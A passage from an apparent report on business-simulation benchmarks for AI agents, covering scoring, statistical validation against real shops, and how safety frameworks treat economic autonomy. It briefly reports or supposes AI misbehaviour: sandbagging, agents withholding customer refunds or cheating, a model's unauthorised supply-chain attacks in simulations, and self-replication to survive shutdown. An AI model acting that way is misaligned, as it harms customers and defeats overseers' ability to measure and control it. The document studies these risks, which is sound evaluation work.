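A simple program is a harder baseline to beat. Chen and colleagues wrote one that keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers and adjusts capacity to recent use. It finished with $15.76 million, more than the best run of any model. The comparison slightly favored the program, because the team tried many settings and reported the best, while the agents had to learn the market as they went. It would be fairer to tune the program on some versions of the market and score it on others.

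Pan and colleagues also wrote strategies for their own market, using only information that the agents could see. The best one made $436,195, more than twice the $188,488 average of the leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It constantly updates its estimates of demand and uses them to set prices, advertising and orders, so it is much closer to expert play than to a simple rule. Pan and colleagues also knew what kind of market they had built. Their result shows that an agent could have earned far more, but an agent without that knowledge might not have worked out how.

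That leaves skilled people, and only *MerchantBench* has used a group of them. Twenty experienced merchants playing three of the eight simulations would need about 1,620 hours at the pace of the one person who played the original Vending-Bench. Because this would take so long, it makes sense to use people in only a few simulations and the simple program in all eight.

The program can also provide a common scale. If the random company scores 0 and the program scores 100, an agent's score is

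100 × (agent − random) ÷ (program − random).

In CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5's best run reached $12.63 million. That run would score 80 if a random company went bankrupt and finished with nothing. The testing body can average such scores across different businesses, but it would make little sense to average dollars from a vending machine and a software company. Where people have played, their median score shows how hard it is to reach 100.

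### Scoring money, conduct and forecasts

The testing body should report three scores and not add them up, because a high profit could otherwise hide fraud.

The first measure is the money left after the business has paid for the model, plus any remaining stock, valued by someone other than the player. The second covers conduct. Agents differ in how many chances they get to misbehave, so each run should contain the same chances, such as ten refunds that the company owes and two markets that require a licence. Over 80 runs, each agent would handle 800 refunds, enough to distinguish an agent that withholds 1 percent of them from one that withholds 3 percent.

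The third score is for forecasts. Chen and colleagues had agents predict each week how much cash they would have four weeks later. In the first month, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, all three of which went bankrupt in every run. This is consistent with the idea that good forecasters understand their business, but the sample is only five models, taken from opposite ends of a ranking. A company that is losing control of its spending is also harder to forecast, which could explain some of the difference.

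Business Arena shows that an agent's total earnings don't reveal how well it does particular tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned the most but turned only 57 percent of customers' inquiries into sales. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best rate, 84 percent, but earned much less. A firm looking for a customer service agent would want to know these rates.

An average can also hide how often companies lose money. In Business Arena, 51 percent of all runs lost money, and only four of the 15 models kept their starting capital in every run. CEO-Bench's main results instead show only each model's best run out of three, so the table adds the outcomes of the other two. Each company started with $1 million.

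| Model | Cash after best run | Bankruptcies | Average days survived, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.08 million | 0 of 3 | 500 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is a close second by best run, but its other two companies failed around day 190. Its average is $3.8 million if those count as zero. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but even its best run lost 63 percent of the capital. If a model's scores follow a bell curve, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above its mean, so ranking by best run favours models with more variable results. The testing body should publish the mean, the median, the share of runs that lost money and the average of the worst tenth of runs,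 which here means the worst eight.

### Checking the test against real shops

Careful design cannot show that the scores predict anything outside the simulations. To find out, the testing body could give the same agents real vending machines in similar office buildings. The problems in the existing field tests suggest some rules:

- Publish the simulated scores first, so that nobody can adjust them later.
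- Assign agents to machines at random and move them every two months, clearing the old stock each time.
- Do not tell the people who fill the machines which model is in charge.
- Have them follow the agent's instructions unless these are unsafe or illegal, and record every exception.
- Charge the business for rent, labour and the model.

The number of agents this requires depends on how strong a relationship the testing body wants to be able to detect. Correlations don't follow a bell curve from sample to sample, but a transformation by the statistician Ronald Fisher makes them nearly do so. For a correlation *r*, the transformed value is

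*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)),

and its standard error is 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3). The number of cases needed is therefore

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ *z*)² + 3.

The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The 0.84 gives 80 percent power, so a study would detect a real correlation of this size four times out of five. For *r* = 0.25, *z* is ½ ln(1.25 ÷ 0.75), or 0.255. Dividing 2.80, the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, by 0.255 and squaring gives just over 120. Adding 3 and rounding up gives 124.

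| True correlation | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 124 |
| 0.4 | 47 |
| 0.6 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 10 |

Wolfe and Roberts followed up 82 graduates who had run companies alone as students, a sample that gave them only a 62 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.25. A study of agents might find a stronger relationship, because the models in a benchmark often differ far more than the students in one class, but noise in the shops' profits would lower the observed correlation. If business ability in the simulations and in real shops correlates at 0.6, but the simulated scores have a reliability of 0.9 and the shop profits only 0.5, the observed correlation would be 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or 0.40. The study would then need 47 agents instead of 20 for the same chance of detecting the relationship. Running each agent in more shops would make its profits a more reliable measure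 and reduce the number of agents needed.

However, each agent counts as one case no matter how many shops it runs, because the question is whether agents with higher simulated scores earn more. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* involved 15 real businesses but only three models, so it provides three cases.

Even 24 models would not be 24 independent cases, because models from one developer share training data and methods. Suppose they come from six developers, four from each, and that any two models from the same developer correlate at 0.7 both in simulated scores and in real profits. The effective number of cases is roughly

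24 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 9.7.

With ten cases, the study could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.8 or stronger. Testing each model with several sets of tools would add some information, since the tools clearly matter, but versions of the same model would resemble one another even more than models from the same developer do.

Steady progress in AI could also raise newer models' simulated and real profits together, even if the simulations tested nothing specific to business. If simulated and real profits each correlated at 0.77 with general capability and had nothing else in common, they would still correlate with each other at 0.59. The testing body should therefore check whether simulated scores predict real profit better than an average of ordinary benchmarks does, preferably among models released within a few months of one another. This check needs more cases than simply correlating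 simulated and real profits, because the simulations are likely to add only a little to what the benchmarks already predict.

With so few models available, a simpler study may be more realistic. The testing body could choose five pairs of agents, using ten different models, and predict from the simulations which agent in each pair will earn more. If the simulations had no predictive value, it would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. Each pair would still need enough shops to establish which agent is better. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation in shop profits would take about 16 shops per agent, or 160 for the whole study, and detecting half a standard deviation would take about 63 per agent. Letting both agents run the same shops in random order would reduce these numbers, because differences between locations would cancel out. Five correct predictions would be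 better evidence than anyone has now, though they would not show how strongly simulation results are related to real earnings.

### A buyer's mistake and a regulator's mistake

How good a test has to be depends on whether overrating or underrating the agent would do more harm. A company that puts an agent in charge of a shop loses money if the test overrates the agent. A safety evaluator checking whether a model could support itself without human help has more reason to worry that the test will miss that ability.

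If an agent covers all its costs in three of ten runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. The buyer should plan on the low end of that range and the safety evaluator on the high end.

A safety evaluator can conclude little from a low score under weak tools. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.6 Sol in CEO-Bench only with Codex would have underestimated it, and users can build better tools after a model's release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns more generally that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its developer did. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations before October 2024 left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it considered the risk of a serious underestimate low.

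A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) suggests either finding a way of testing that overcomes the sandbagging or assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. In a business simulation, the evaluator might set that bound from the model's best result with any tools, or from the result of a similar model that shows no sign of sandbagging.

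The best result from several runs would mislead a buyer, but it is useful in a test of economic autonomy because an agent that can copy itself needs only one copy to succeed. If each copy has a 10 percent chance of supporting itself and the copies fail independently, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Copies of one model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real chance may be lower.

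The two users should also treat dishonest income differently. A buyer should subtract any income from cheating, since a real company would risk lawsuits and lost customers. A safety evaluator should count it, because an agent that has escaped control may not obey the law. AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the victims rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. A test that allowed only honest trade would miss what an agent could earn from such attacks.

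Buyers who pick the winner from a ranking can overestimate it, because the top score is partly luck. The best of 12 agents will typically score about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. Under the assumptions behind the 80-run design, a buyer who ranks the agents on a single run of one simulation should expect the winner's advantage in a different business to be only about 0.5 standard deviations. After the full 80 runs, the expected advantage is about 1.4. Buyers should also test the finalists with the tools and instructions their company will use.

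### How safety frameworks treat economic autonomy

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. Early frameworks treated the ability to earn money as a serious warning sign. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four risk levels. It gave completing a job on the freelance site Fiverr as an example of Medium risk, and it rated a model Critical, the highest level, if the model could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), a model reached "Autonomy level 1" if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

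Developers have since moved away from these thresholds. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint that leads to more testing but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None concerns earning money, and Google's 2026 framework has no separate level for acquiring resources.

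In 2025, OpenAI moved autonomous replication, including a model's ability to acquire resources for its own operations, to its "Research Categories", which it studies but sets no thresholds for. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control partly as autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. That part of the definition covers stealing money but not earning it. OpenAI's position may change again, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of its main framework.

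The developers have reasons for this. Anthropic concluded that autonomous replication, at the level it had first considered, did not call for its next set of safeguards. OpenAI judged that it did not yet understand well enough how the ability would lead to severe harm. An agent that can pay for its own computing power but do nothing else dangerous is a limited threat. To survive determined attempts to shut it down, an agent would probably need hacking skills that the frameworks already cover. But an agent's other dangerous abilities are harder to contain if it can fund itself, so economic autonomy is still worth measuring even without a threshold.

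AISI measures part of economic autonomy with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks built by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues. The tasks cover four abilities an agent would need to replicate by itself, including obtaining money or computing power. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at this early stage of replication but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself in practice.

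RepliBench also tests separate steps, so it cannot show whether an agent's income keeps up with its costs. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. At the first level, agents use tools but depend on a sponsor. At the second, they earn enough to cover their own costs. At the third, they can also replace copies faster than anyone shuts them down, and at the fourth, they can also adapt their own methods and code. RepliBench mainly tests skills for the third level. The simulated shops come closer to testing the second but mostly leave out the cost of the model, so a developer would have to combine the two kinds of test to find out which level an agent has reached.

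OpenAI gives five conditions for moving an ability back onto its main list, and one is that somebody can measure it. Simulations that predicted profits in real shops would do much to meet that condition. They would not show that the ability meets the other four, which include a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
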